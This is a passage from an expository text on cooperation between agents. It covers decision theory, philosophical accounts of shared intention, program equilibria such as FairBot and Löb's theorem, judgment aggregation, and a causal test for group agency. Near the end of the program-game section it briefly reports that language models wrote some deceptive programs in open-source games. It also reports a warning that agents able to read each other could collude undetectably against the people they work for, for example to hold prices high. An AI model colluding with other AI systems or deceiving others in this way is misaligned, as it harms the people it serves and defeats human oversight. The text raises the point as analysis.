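However likely Blue is to cooperate, Red has reason to cooperate only if its choice carries information about Blue's. If Blue cooperates 90% of the time whatever Red does, Red gets 2.7 on average by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting. Suppose instead that Blue runs Red's program with probability c, and otherwise cooperates half the time regardless of what Red does. The chance that their choices match is then c + (1 − c)/2, which exceeds 5/7 if c is above 3/7.

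Agents can also discover that they are similar by playing. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents that care only about the current round do not know that they are identical. With the example's payoffs, cooperating is better once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose each agent initially puts that chance at 10%, and that for the first few rounds, each further defection halves the chance that an unrelated program would have made the same moves. Both defect at first, and each matching move raises their estimate, which reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so they cooperate from the fifth round on.

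But the initial estimate can also be too low for this to happen. If 5% of unrelated programs would defect forever against a defector, the robots have to start with an estimate above about 4.8%, or they will never stop defecting. The rules of the game don't determine which estimate they should start with.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they construct beliefs that do, again with a shared oracle. Unlike agents that reason to a fixed order of theory of mind, these agents have no highest level of reasoning about each other. But an agent that accurately predicts what happens can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Red may believe that entering aisle 5 would be a disaster, so it never enters and never learns that the aisle is safe. In the general setting, where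 agents may be uncertain even about their rewards, Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable beliefs like Red's can make any set of deterministic policies look optimal to the agents that follow them. Treating one's own actions as evidence could make this worse, because Red may take leaving its usual route as a sign that it lives in a bad world.

### Evidence or cause?

Red's reason for cooperating with its copy comes from evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Causal decision theory considers only what each action would cause. The robots choose separately and at the same time, so Red's choice can't affect Blue's, and Red scores more by defecting whatever Blue does. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting even against an exact copy, although cooperating would be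 evidence that Blue will cooperate too.

This objection to evidential reasoning has some intuitive force. Suppose a battery fault makes robots more likely to prefer the slow route. Taking the slow route is then evidence of a fault, so a robot that wanted good news about its battery would take the fast route, even though doing so would not repair the battery. Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that Red can notice its preference before it chooses, and its choice then gives it no further evidence about the battery. But the same answer limits the case for cooperation. If Red could work out beforehand what its program would choose, it would already know what its copy would choose, and its own choice would no longer be evidence.

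Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside the world. This suits an engineer adjusting a machine, but not an agent whose deliberation is part of the world and resembles its partner's. They argue that an agent that ignores this connection makes less accurate predictions and gets worse results.

The claim about predictions seems too strong. A causal reasoner can accept that its copy will make the same choice, and can correctly predict that both will defect. It denies only that the match is a reason to cooperate. The claim about results is more convincing, since two evidential copies get 3 each and two causal copies get 1 each. But it matters mainly for choosing which program to install. An engineer who gives both robots the same program causes both choices, so even under causal decision theory the engineer should install a program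 that cooperates with its copies.

The two theories still disagree about robots from different makers that merely tend to choose alike, because no single decision causes both choices. Whether a 75% chance of a match is a reason for Red to cooperate depends on which theory is right. Programs that can read each other's code could instead cooperate on the basis of a proof about what the other will do.

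### Predicting an act without knowing the goal

Even an agent that predicts its partner perfectly may not know what the partner wants. In matching pennies with the payoffs in the table, suppose Red comes to value meeting Blue in aisle 1 at 1.5 instead of 1. Red is now indifferent between the aisles when 1.5q = 1 − q, so in the new equilibrium Blue chooses aisle 1 with probability q = 0.4. Red still chooses each aisle half the time, because its probabilities have to keep Blue indifferent and Blue's payoffs have not changed. An observer might wrongly conclude from Red's even split that it likes the aisles equally, because the evidence of its new preference is in Blue's behaviour.

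Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is similarly ambiguous. Red may cooperate with its copy, Blue, because it treats its own choice as evidence of Blue's, or because it cares about Blue's payoff. Meulemans and colleagues describe another possibility, in which an agent wrongly believes that its move causes the other agent to make the same move. Blue could predict Red's cooperation perfectly in all three cases. But if Green replaced Blue, and Red knew that Green ran an unrelated program, a Red that cared about its partner's payoff would still cooperate, while a Red that had relied on similarity would defect.

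## Intentions that wait on one another

Two robots can predict each other perfectly without working together. In a busy aisle, every robot allows for the others' paths, and each may be doing the best it can given what the rest do, but they have no common project. To move the heavy crate together, Red and Blue seem to need a shared intention to move it. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain how two agents could share an intention.

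### Velleman's puzzle

Velleman (1997) begins *How To Share An Intention* by distinguishing goals from intentions. Someone can aim at both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship for the same year, knowing that they can't have both, and let the institutions decide. But they can't rationally plan on getting both, because an intention settles a question that is up to the agent, and that question can have only one answer.

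Whether the crate moves is up to both robots. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the resulting argument in steps. With robots in place of people, it goes roughly like this:

1. An intention settles the question it is about.
2. If Red intends that the two robots move the crate, Red's intention settles whether they will.
3. If Red's intention settles this, Blue's intention cannot.
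4. So if Red intends that they move the crate, Blue cannot rationally intend the same.
5. So the robots cannot both rationally intend that they move the crate.

Some easy solutions leave the robots without a shared intention. If Blue always obeyed Red, Red could settle what both of them did, but the intention would be Red's alone. If Red intends only to lift the north end and Blue only the south end, neither robot's intention is about moving the crate. The robots may still have the same goal, but Velleman considers that unproblematic and therefore not very interesting.

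The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had met a similar difficulty earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) explains that Sellars considered the idea that other people's actions are partly up to me because I can influence them, but later called this solution superficial. It would let Red plan around Blue as it plans around a door it can push open, which isn't the same as planning with Blue.

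### Bratman's interlocking intentions

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) gives the most developed answer. In its example, two friends walk together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them at the same pace, and nobody bumps into anybody. All three may be in a Nash equilibrium and know it, even if the stranger would like to hold the friends up but sees no way to do so. Something other than the equilibrium must therefore distinguish the friends from the stranger.

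Bratman tries to build it out of ordinary individual intentions. For the robots, the conditions are roughly these:

- Each robot intends that they move the crate.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Red does not intend to drag Blue along by force.
- Each intends their detailed plans to fit together. If Red prefers dock 1 and Blue prefers dock 2, they will look for a compromise and won't try to trick each other.
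- Each is willing to help the other if help is needed and not too costly.
- Each keeps its intention only while it knows that the other still has one.
- Each adjusts to the other along the way, in order to get the crate moved.
- All of this is common knowledge.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, but allows that there may be other ways to share one. Common knowledge is hard to achieve for robots with unreliable radios, and Bratman uses only an informal version of it.

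The condition about keeping the intention answers Velleman. Red's and Blue's intentions would each lapse if the other did, and both robots know that they will move the crate if and only if both intend to. The two intentions therefore settle together whether the crate moves. If "settles" means "settles, given that Blue's intention stays in place", step 2 of the argument is true, but step 3 is false because the outcome still depends on Blue. If it means "settles whatever Blue intends", step 3 is true and step 2 is false. Velleman accepts in a footnote that Bratman has refuted the objection.

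The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* compares Bratman's reply to planning an afternoon on the beach because the forecast is good. I don't control the sun, but I can still intend to sunbathe if I can reasonably predict the weather. Bratman's account of acting together requires more than prediction, because his other conditions require Red to help Blue and to make plans that fit with Blue's. Red therefore can't treat Blue just like the weather, which perhaps would be incompatible with acting together.

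A more serious gap is how the intentions begin. Bratman requires them to depend on each other only once they exist, and says it would be puzzling if each also needed the other to start. But two cautious robots might be in that position, each waiting for the other to commit first.

### Does the explanation go in a circle?

Bratman explains acting together by attributing to each agent an intention "that we act". If "we act" already means "we act together, cooperatively", the explanation is circular.

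Bratman's defence is to describe the activity neutrally, without presupposing cooperation. In one sense the friends and the stranger are all "walking down the street together", and that is the sense to use when stating the intentions. For the crate, a neutral description might be that it reaches the dock with one robot at each end. The remaining conditions then make the activity cooperative. This works well for physical tasks, but a conversation is harder to describe neutrally, and Bratman suggests building such cases up from simpler ones. Negotiating and making agreements present the same difficulty, so the defence is least secure for activities that artificial agents often need.

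*Collective Intentions and Actions* (Searle 2010, first published in 1990) avoids the circle by leaving shared intention undefined and treating "we intend" as a basic kind of attitude that no combination of "I intend" can replace. In one of Searle's examples, people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece there might make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers are doing something together.

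Another example is meant to refute an account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, in which each member of a group intends to do their part and believes that the conditions for success are met. Suppose that a class of business graduates all believe that humanity benefits when everybody pursues their own interests. Each sets out to get rich, intending to do their part in helping humanity. They seem to meet the definition, but they aren't acting together.

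Searle's objection to that account is convincing, but an engineer couldn't work out what to build from his alternative. A variable called "we intend" in Red's program would do nothing until somebody specified how it should affect Red's planning, and a list like Bratman's is one way to specify that. Searle also holds that an individual could have a we-intention while hallucinating everyone else. Red and Blue could therefore each have a we-intention without sharing one, for instance if Red's concerned dock 1 and Blue's concerned dock 2.

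Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, also starts from a basic notion, joint commitment, but one that holds between the agents. People share an intention when they are jointly committed to act, as far as possible, like a single body with that intention. A joint commitment comes into force once each person has openly expressed readiness for it and this is common knowledge. Normally, no one can then cancel or change it alone.

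In Gilbert's main example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops when Queenie stops and says she is going no further. Rom will probably feel that she can't just decide that. If their shared intention consisted of two personal intentions, she could, because anyone can drop a personal intention at will. Bratman agrees that people who act together commonly have obligations to each other, but he traces these to promises and reliance. He describes two people who sing together after each has said "no obligations". Gilbert responds to a similar case by saying that the singers have agreed to set their obligations aside, which presupposes that they had some.

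Gilbert even thinks that a shared intention can survive when nobody personally intends to carry it out. Ned and Olive agree to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway. Gilbert thinks that if somebody asks how far they intend to go, Olive can truthfully answer "to the top". That answer may be right about what they owe each other, but it is wrong as a prediction, since neither will get there. An observer who wants to know what a pair of agents will do should therefore attribute their personal intentions as well as the shared one.

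Critics have also accused Gilbert of circularity, because people who openly express readiness to one another already seem to be doing something together. Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic, so, like Searle, she does not have to define it. But her account of how it arises should not depend on an earlier joint commitment.

### A joint commitment for machines

Computer scientists needed a definition precise enough for a program to follow. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, supplied one, called a joint persistent goal. Let p be the outcome, say that the crate is at the dock, and let q be the reason for wanting it, say that a customer has ordered it. Red and Blue have p as a joint persistent goal if

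- they mutually believe that p is not yet true,
- they mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true, and
- they go on mutually believing that each has p as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

Mutual belief here is like common knowledge, with belief in place of knowledge at every level. Red has p as a weak goal in any one of these situations:

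- Red does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- Red believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.
- Red believes that p can never be true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.

The definition uses a weak goal because teammates can learn different things. Suppose it instead required both robots to keep p as an ordinary goal until they mutually believed it was impossible. If Red alone found out that the dock had closed for good, the definition would require it to keep delivering the crate as a goal, but a rational agent does not pursue what it believes to be impossible. Letting the commitment lapse whenever mutual belief failed would be no better, because any passing doubt would then dissolve the team.

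With the weak goal, Red may stop trying to deliver the crate as soon as it learns that the crate has already arrived or can't be delivered, but it then has to tell Blue. Levesque and colleagues prove that the commitment to the outcome then turns into a commitment to make the outcome's status mutually believed. Blue can therefore count on Red to say if the work has become pointless, and can keep working without constantly checking on Red.

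Levesque and colleagues illustrate the need for this duty with two drivers in a convoy. For a numerical example, suppose the robots are taking the crate down a long aisle with Blue in front. Under the stag hunt payoffs, Red should stay only if it is at least 7/8 sure that Blue will continue. On 10% of days the dock is closed, which only Blue can see, and Blue stops and leaves. On 30% of the days when the dock is open, Blue stops for a minute to let its motor cool.

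If Blue has no duty to tell Red, a stop could mean either thing. The probability that Blue will carry on is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.37 ≈ 73%

This is below 7/8, so Red leaves. On 27% of all days the robots abandon a crate they could have delivered, although both wanted to deliver it and neither did anything unreasonable. Blue can foresee this, and may drive on with an overheating motor so that Red won't draw the wrong conclusion.

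If Blue always reports a closed dock, a stop without a message means that Blue is still committed. Even if the radio loses one message in ten, the probability that Blue will carry on after a silent stop is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.01), or about 96%, so Red waits. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe the general trade-off, in which team members accept some extra work in return for protection against failures and misunderstandings.

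The definition is not circular, because it is built from individual beliefs and goals, and p can be a plain fact about where the crate is. It also avoids Velleman's puzzle, because two agents can have the same goal without either claiming to settle the matter. Its weaknesses are practical. Levesque and colleagues assume that the robots can always eventually reach mutual belief, but this isn't guaranteed if messages sometimes get lost. Writing an expiry time into q partly solves this problem. The definition also gives Red no way to recognise a committed partner, and if Red suspects Blue's motives, or even believes that Blue suspects it of doing so, they have no joint commitment.

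### "I will if you will"

Velleman's own account of shared intention explains how two cautious agents get started, which nothing above does. It uses an ordinary exchange in which one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other replies "Then I will".

If two people each waited for the other to start walking, they would never leave. Velleman borrows an idea from Gilbert's earlier work and makes each person's action depend on the other's commitment rather than on the other's action. Saying "I will if you will" already creates a conditional commitment, because the speaker would rather not have said something false. The other person's reply meets the speaker's condition, and the speaker's offer has already met the reply's condition. Velleman counts the two statements together as a single intention that two people literally share. The speakers don't need an earlier shared intention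 to make these statements, because one only has to want to start the exchange and the other to finish it. Gilbert rejects this reading and denies that joint commitments are made of conditional personal ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that intentions like these don't settle whether anyone will act. If Red will act if and only if Blue does, and Blue will act if and only if Red does, both rules are satisfied whether both act or neither does. Velleman raises another difficulty, which is that my intention depends on your having a similar one, but what counts as similar depends on what mine is. One proposal was to require that the two intentions have the same wording, but somebody might use "will" to mean "won't". In a footnote, Velleman points out that the same problem had come up for programs in work on the prisoner's dilemma.

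### A proof that both will cooperate

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing an action. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, which implements the "same wording" proposal by cooperating if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot, but it will defect against a copy of itself that has one extra space.

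FairBot instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Barász, Christiano and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Its proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, Peano arithmetic can also prove statements about programs and about its own proofs. The notation □φ stands for the statement "φ has a proof".

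Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, each looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that they do not:

**If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.**

Let r be "Red cooperates" and b be "Blue cooperates", and let both robots run FairBot.

1. Red cooperates exactly when b has a proof, so r ↔ □b. Likewise, b ↔ □r.
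2. Let φ be "r and b". A proof of φ would yield a proof of r and a proof of b.
3. So if φ has a proof, both robots cooperate. That is, □φ → φ.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. Both robots find what they need, and both cooperate.

The theorem has a short proof. Let ψ be a sentence that means "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true". If ψ has a proof, Peano arithmetic can verify that it does, and combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ. So □ψ → □φ. We assumed that □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ. This is what ψ means, so we have proved ψ. It follows that □ψ is true and provable, and therefore so is φ. The proof relies on a self-referring sentence, as did the contradiction about Ann and Bob.

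This also answers the worry that conditional intentions don't determine what either agent will do. If each agent cooperates exactly when the other does (r ↔ b and b ↔ r), mutual defection is as consistent as mutual cooperation. Mutual defection becomes impossible if each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will (r ↔ □b and b ↔ □r). Depending on a proof about the other's choice, rather than directly on the choice, removes the deadlock. Velleman's speakers escape it in much the same way, by responding to each other's commitments.

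As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Blue can therefore get at most 3 against FairBot, and it gets 3 by running FairBot too, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBots, they can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different systems of proof. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would earn 5 by defecting.

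FairBot works without attributing any goal to the other program. If the crate slipped, a robot running only FairBot would not help its partner, so two FairBots are far from having a shared intention in Bratman's sense. They do solve the problem of who commits first, but only for one action.

### Simulating instead of proving

Red could also find out what Blue will do by running Blue's program. If Blue's program then runs Red's, the simulations never end. In 2019 the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld proposed stopping them with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result.

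If both robots use this program, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright. Every level above it copies that choice, so both robots always cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 5%.

A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose Blue defects at random on a small fraction δ of runs. It gains 2δ, because it gets 5 instead of 3 when it defects. But Red's simulation also shows a defection on a fraction δ of runs, and Red copies it unless it has cooperated outright, which costs Blue 3(1 − ε)δ. Defecting does not pay as long as

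3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3

This is the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat, and for the same reason, except that Red now retaliates in the same round. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof and "less mind-bending".

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different kinds of program can cooperate with each other. A short argument suggests that FairBot and the simulator can. If Red runs FairBot and Blue runs the simulator, Blue is certain to cooperate whenever Red does. A proof that Red cooperates would therefore give Red a proof that Blue cooperates, and Red would then cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate.

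### From theorems to working agents

Small changes to a program can destroy cooperation. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects will both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Let d be the statement "both defect". If d had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other defects, and would defect. So □d → d, and by Löb's theorem both defect, just as two FairBots both cooperate by the same kind of argument.

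A real program also has to stop searching at some point. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs up to length k. They defect if k is too small for any proof, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that they cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k has to be as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, an engineer can't say how much computing time two such robots would need.

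AI systems have made the proofs easier to produce. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens in every pairing from a library of eight programs. Some were written by hand, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced the rest. This shows that a capable prover can analyse short, carefully written programs, but not that the programs could find the proofs themselves during a game, with a limited budget.

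Large neural networks are a harder case, because Red could have a complete copy of the numbers in Blue's network and still have no practical way to prove what Blue will do. One response is to accept weaker evidence than proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. Levine also points to logical induction, a method that assigns something like a probability to a statement before anyone has proved or disproved it. Either method could help Red judge an unfamiliar program, but an agent that cooperates on a good guess loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

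Another response is for the network to write a short program that plays on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on this, both in pairs and in evolving populations. The models had to predict and classify strategies from their code, as well as write their own. Some of their programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. So even readable code can mislead a reader who relies on judgement. FairBot would avoid this deception because it cooperates only when it can prove that its partner will cooperate, but it would also refuse many honest partners whose code was too complicated to prove anything about.

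Letting a short program play also brings back the problem of verification. Even if Blue's program is perfectly clear, Red needs assurance that Blue is really running it and will not override the result. If agents can get that assurance, they may use it against the people they work for. Levine warns that agents that can read each other might collude in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. For example, two pricing agents could use FairBot's argument to keep their prices high without exchanging any messages.

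## When a group has a goal that its members lack

Two pricing agents that collude both want high prices, so an observer who treats them as one firm attributes to the pair only goals that both agents have. But a group can settle on something that most of its members reject. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to deploy new software, and all agree to deploy it if and only if it is both fast and safe.

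| | Fast? | Safe? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each agent's own judgements are consistent. Most agents accept "fast" and most accept "safe", which together require deployment, yet most vote against deploying.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges may split on these questions just as the agents do. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In a more extreme example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective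 and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three conditions pass by two votes to one, although nobody wants to give up the pay rise.

### Why changing the voting rule does not help

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the members' judgements on some propositions into group judgements on the same propositions. These include at least two basic propositions, such as "fast" and "safe", along with "fast and safe" and its negation. The rule must meet three conditions:

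- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgements the members might hold, as long as each member is rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee that the group will be rational. A group is rational here if it accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts (deductive closure).

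The three agents are enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must treat equally popular propositions alike. "Fast" has two supporters, "safe" has two, and "not both fast and safe" also has two (agents 1 and 2), so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "fast and safe", which implies "fast", and it again contradicts itself.

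Larger groups with an odd number of members face the same problem, because we can add pairs in which one member accepts both "fast" and "safe" and the other accepts neither. With an even number, "fast and safe" and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

### Letting the group reason from its premises

The agents can avoid the contradiction by voting only on "fast" and "safe" and deducing the rest. They will then deploy the software, although only agent 3 thinks they should. Employees who followed the same procedure would give up their pay rise even though all of them opposed doing so. This procedure violates systematicity, because the group no longer decides every proposition by the same kind of vote.

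The procedure works only if the members agree on which propositions are the premises. An agent that is sure deployment would be a mistake might treat that as a premise and infer that the software is slow or unsafe. The procedure also rewards dishonesty. Agent 1 believes that the software is fast but opposes deployment, and it can prevent deployment by voting that the software is slow. Its vote would then be poor evidence of what it believes.

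List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid the paradox. The group could let one member decide, which violates anonymity. It could also require more than (k − 1)/k of the members to agree before it accepts any of k propositions. With three propositions, this means more than two thirds, so our three agents would have to be unanimous, and the group would end up with no view on any of the propositions.

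Majority voting also works if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the majority is as consistent as that member. The three agents cannot line up this way. With agent 3 in the middle, supporters and opponents are on separate sides for "fast" and "safe", but the only supporter of "deploy" is between two opponents. Any other order fails on "fast" or "safe".

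Groups that act over time can rarely avoid this issue. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it treats each vote separately, it may promise things it cannot deliver together. To stay consistent, it has to take its earlier votes into account, and it may then reach a position that few of its members hold. Similarly, once the three agents organise their later choices around deployment, deployment is a goal of the group even though two of them oppose it.

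### Does the group's goal do anything?

List has since defended a realist view of group agents, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. On this view, an agent needs representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A well-organised firm, court or state can have all of these. The three agents may qualify too, if they keep a record of the group's judgements and act on it.

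The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that a group's actions always begin with its members. The members' votes and the counting rule already explain why the software goes live, so the group's goal doesn't seem to be a further cause. He thinks only a conscious individual literally has intentions, and a group has them only in an "as if" sense.

List's reply is that the social sciences treat firms and states as goal-directed, and could not otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. This reply is strongest when a group's members change. A record of last week's votes does not predict what the group will do after it replaces agent 2, but the description "it deploys whatever it judges fast and safe" still may. That description does not assume any force beyond the members' votes, just as saying that Dennett's stockbroker places an order does not assume any force beyond the movement of fingers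 on a telephone.

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit go further and argue that we cannot readily reduce facts about group agents to facts about individuals, or predict them from facts about the members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this conclusion does not follow from their two main grounds, which are that groups must often believe what few members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition must often depend on its members' attitudes to others. The deployment example supports this criticism, because anyone who knew the procedure and the votes on "fast" and "safe" could predict the group's decision perfectly, even though the votes on "deploy" alone would not be enough.

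A group therefore need not be mysterious or unpredictable to have a goal that its members lack. The remaining question is when attributing a goal to the group is worthwhile.

### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on interventions, which are deliberate changes to part of a system. An observer starts with a detailed model that includes every member and a simpler model in which one agent pursues one goal. The observer changes something in the detailed model, such as a payoff, and works out what the members will do. The observer then makes the corresponding change in the simpler model and works out what the single agent will do. The group counts as a collective agent if the two models agree after every such change.

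In symbols, the condition is

P(τ(V) after the change y) = P*(V* after the change ω(y))

V is everything that happens in the detailed model, and V* is the same for the simpler one. The function τ translates events from the detailed model into the simpler one, and ω translates changes. If several equilibria are possible, the two models must agree on the whole set.

This applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups with a stricter standard of success, because the simpler model must predict what would happen under changed conditions as well as what usually happens. It also gives a better answer to Velasquez, since the group's goal can matter causally in the sense that changing it changes the outcome, even if every such change works through the members. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial goals, such as valuing every outcome equally, by requiring the group's policy to respond to at least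 some changes.

### The actor and the critic

In actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's goal is a high prediction. Neither is pursuing the reward itself, since the critic does just as well when it correctly predicts a failure, and the actor does just as well when a high prediction is false.

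Suppose such a system steers a delivery robot. It gets a reward of 1 on 90% of deliveries that arrive on time and on 10% of those that arrive late. Aisle 1 gets the crate there on time half the time, and aisle 2 three quarters of the time. The expected rewards are

- aisle 1: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- aisle 2: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The critic predicts these figures and the actor chooses aisle 2. If roadworks reduce aisle 2's chance of an on-time delivery to one quarter, its expected reward falls to 0.3. The critic lowers its prediction, and the actor switches to aisle 1. A simpler model, in which one agent chooses the aisle with the higher expected reward, predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models predict the same choice for every combination of these probabilities, so the whole system pursues reward although neither the actor nor the critic does.

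Their proof explains why the system acts as if it had an incentive to affect whether the crate arrives on time, even though an established method for reading incentives off a causal diagram had suggested that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Other researchers had proposed treating the system as a single agent, but had not explained what justified doing so.

The result depends on which changes the observer considers. Suppose an engineer fixes the critic's prediction for aisle 2 at 0.7 during the roadworks. The actor will keep using aisle 2, and the system will stop pursuing reward. This does not contradict the simpler model, which has no critic and so cannot represent the engineer's change. The model also assumes that the critic predicts accurately for both aisles, although the critic's goal depends only on its prediction for the aisle the actor takes. A critic that wrongly predicted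 0.2 for aisle 2 would keep the actor in aisle 1 and never get the data to correct its prediction.

### Why a shared goal may not be enough

The actor and the critic form one agent even though their goals differ, but two robots with exactly the same goal may not form one. Suppose two robots, Red and Blue, both get 2 if they meet at dock 2, 1 if they meet at dock 1, and 0 if they miss each other. Jørgensen and colleagues give this example in abstract form.

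If each robot chooses its best response to the other, they may both go to dock 2 or both go to dock 1, since neither gains by switching docks alone. A single agent controlling both robots would always choose dock 2. The single-agent model therefore wrongly rules out dock 1, and the robots fail the test. They pass if each chooses as though the other will see its choice and respond, because each then expects the other to follow it to dock 2.

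A group can therefore fail to be an agent because of how its members reason, even when their goals do not conflict. This differs from lacking a shared intention, which depends on the members' attitudes to one another. Those attitudes count in the causal test only where they affect behaviour.

### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also use the test to measure how nearly a group acts as one agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with between 99 and 412 citizens in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c values the result at

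aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The experimenters then made pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new level.

Their simpler model replaces all the citizens of a country with one agent whose preferences have the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. Setting the derivative of its value to zero gives the level it would choose:

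q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

They compared three voting rules. To see how the rules differ, imagine a country with three citizens whose ideal levels of pollution are 2, 3 and 10. Each citizen's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the actual level and their ideal.

| Voting rule | How it sets the level | Result | Result if a tax lowers the third ideal to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Minimises total dissatisfaction, with payments that reward honesty | 5 | 4 |
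| Median | Takes the middle vote | 3 | 3 |
| Random dictator | Follows one citizen chosen at random | 2, 3 or 10 | 2, 3 or 7 |

In a standard version of VCG, each citizen pays for the dissatisfaction that their report causes the others. Without the third citizen, the level would be 2.5 and the other two would have a total dissatisfaction of 0.5. At a level of 5, their total is 13, so the third citizen pays the difference, 12.5. If the third citizen exaggerated and claimed an ideal of 13, the level would rise to 6. Their own dissatisfaction would fall by 9, from 25 to 16, but their payment would rise by 12, so they do better by reporting honestly. The country then acts as if it wanted a level of 5, which is no citizen's ideal.

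The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences should alter each country's preferences. They tested it on 500 new examples and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution level before any change (or the average level, for the random dictator). The errors below are totals for the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
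|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly checks the method. The sum of the citizens' preferences has exactly the same form as one citizen's preferences, so each country is a single agent under this rule, and the remaining error comes from the learning process. The median result is more informative because nothing guarantees it in advance. But the experimenters drew the citizens' preferences evenly from fairly narrow ranges, which probably keeps the median close to the VCG result. A country with two sharply opposed camps would be a harder test.

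Under a random dictator, a country pursues somebody's goal each time, but the goal changes with every draw. The simpler model did not include who had been chosen, so it could not have predicted these changes. Its failure shows that the country has no single stable goal, even though each decision may be perfectly goal-directed.

### Ruling out a group-level agent

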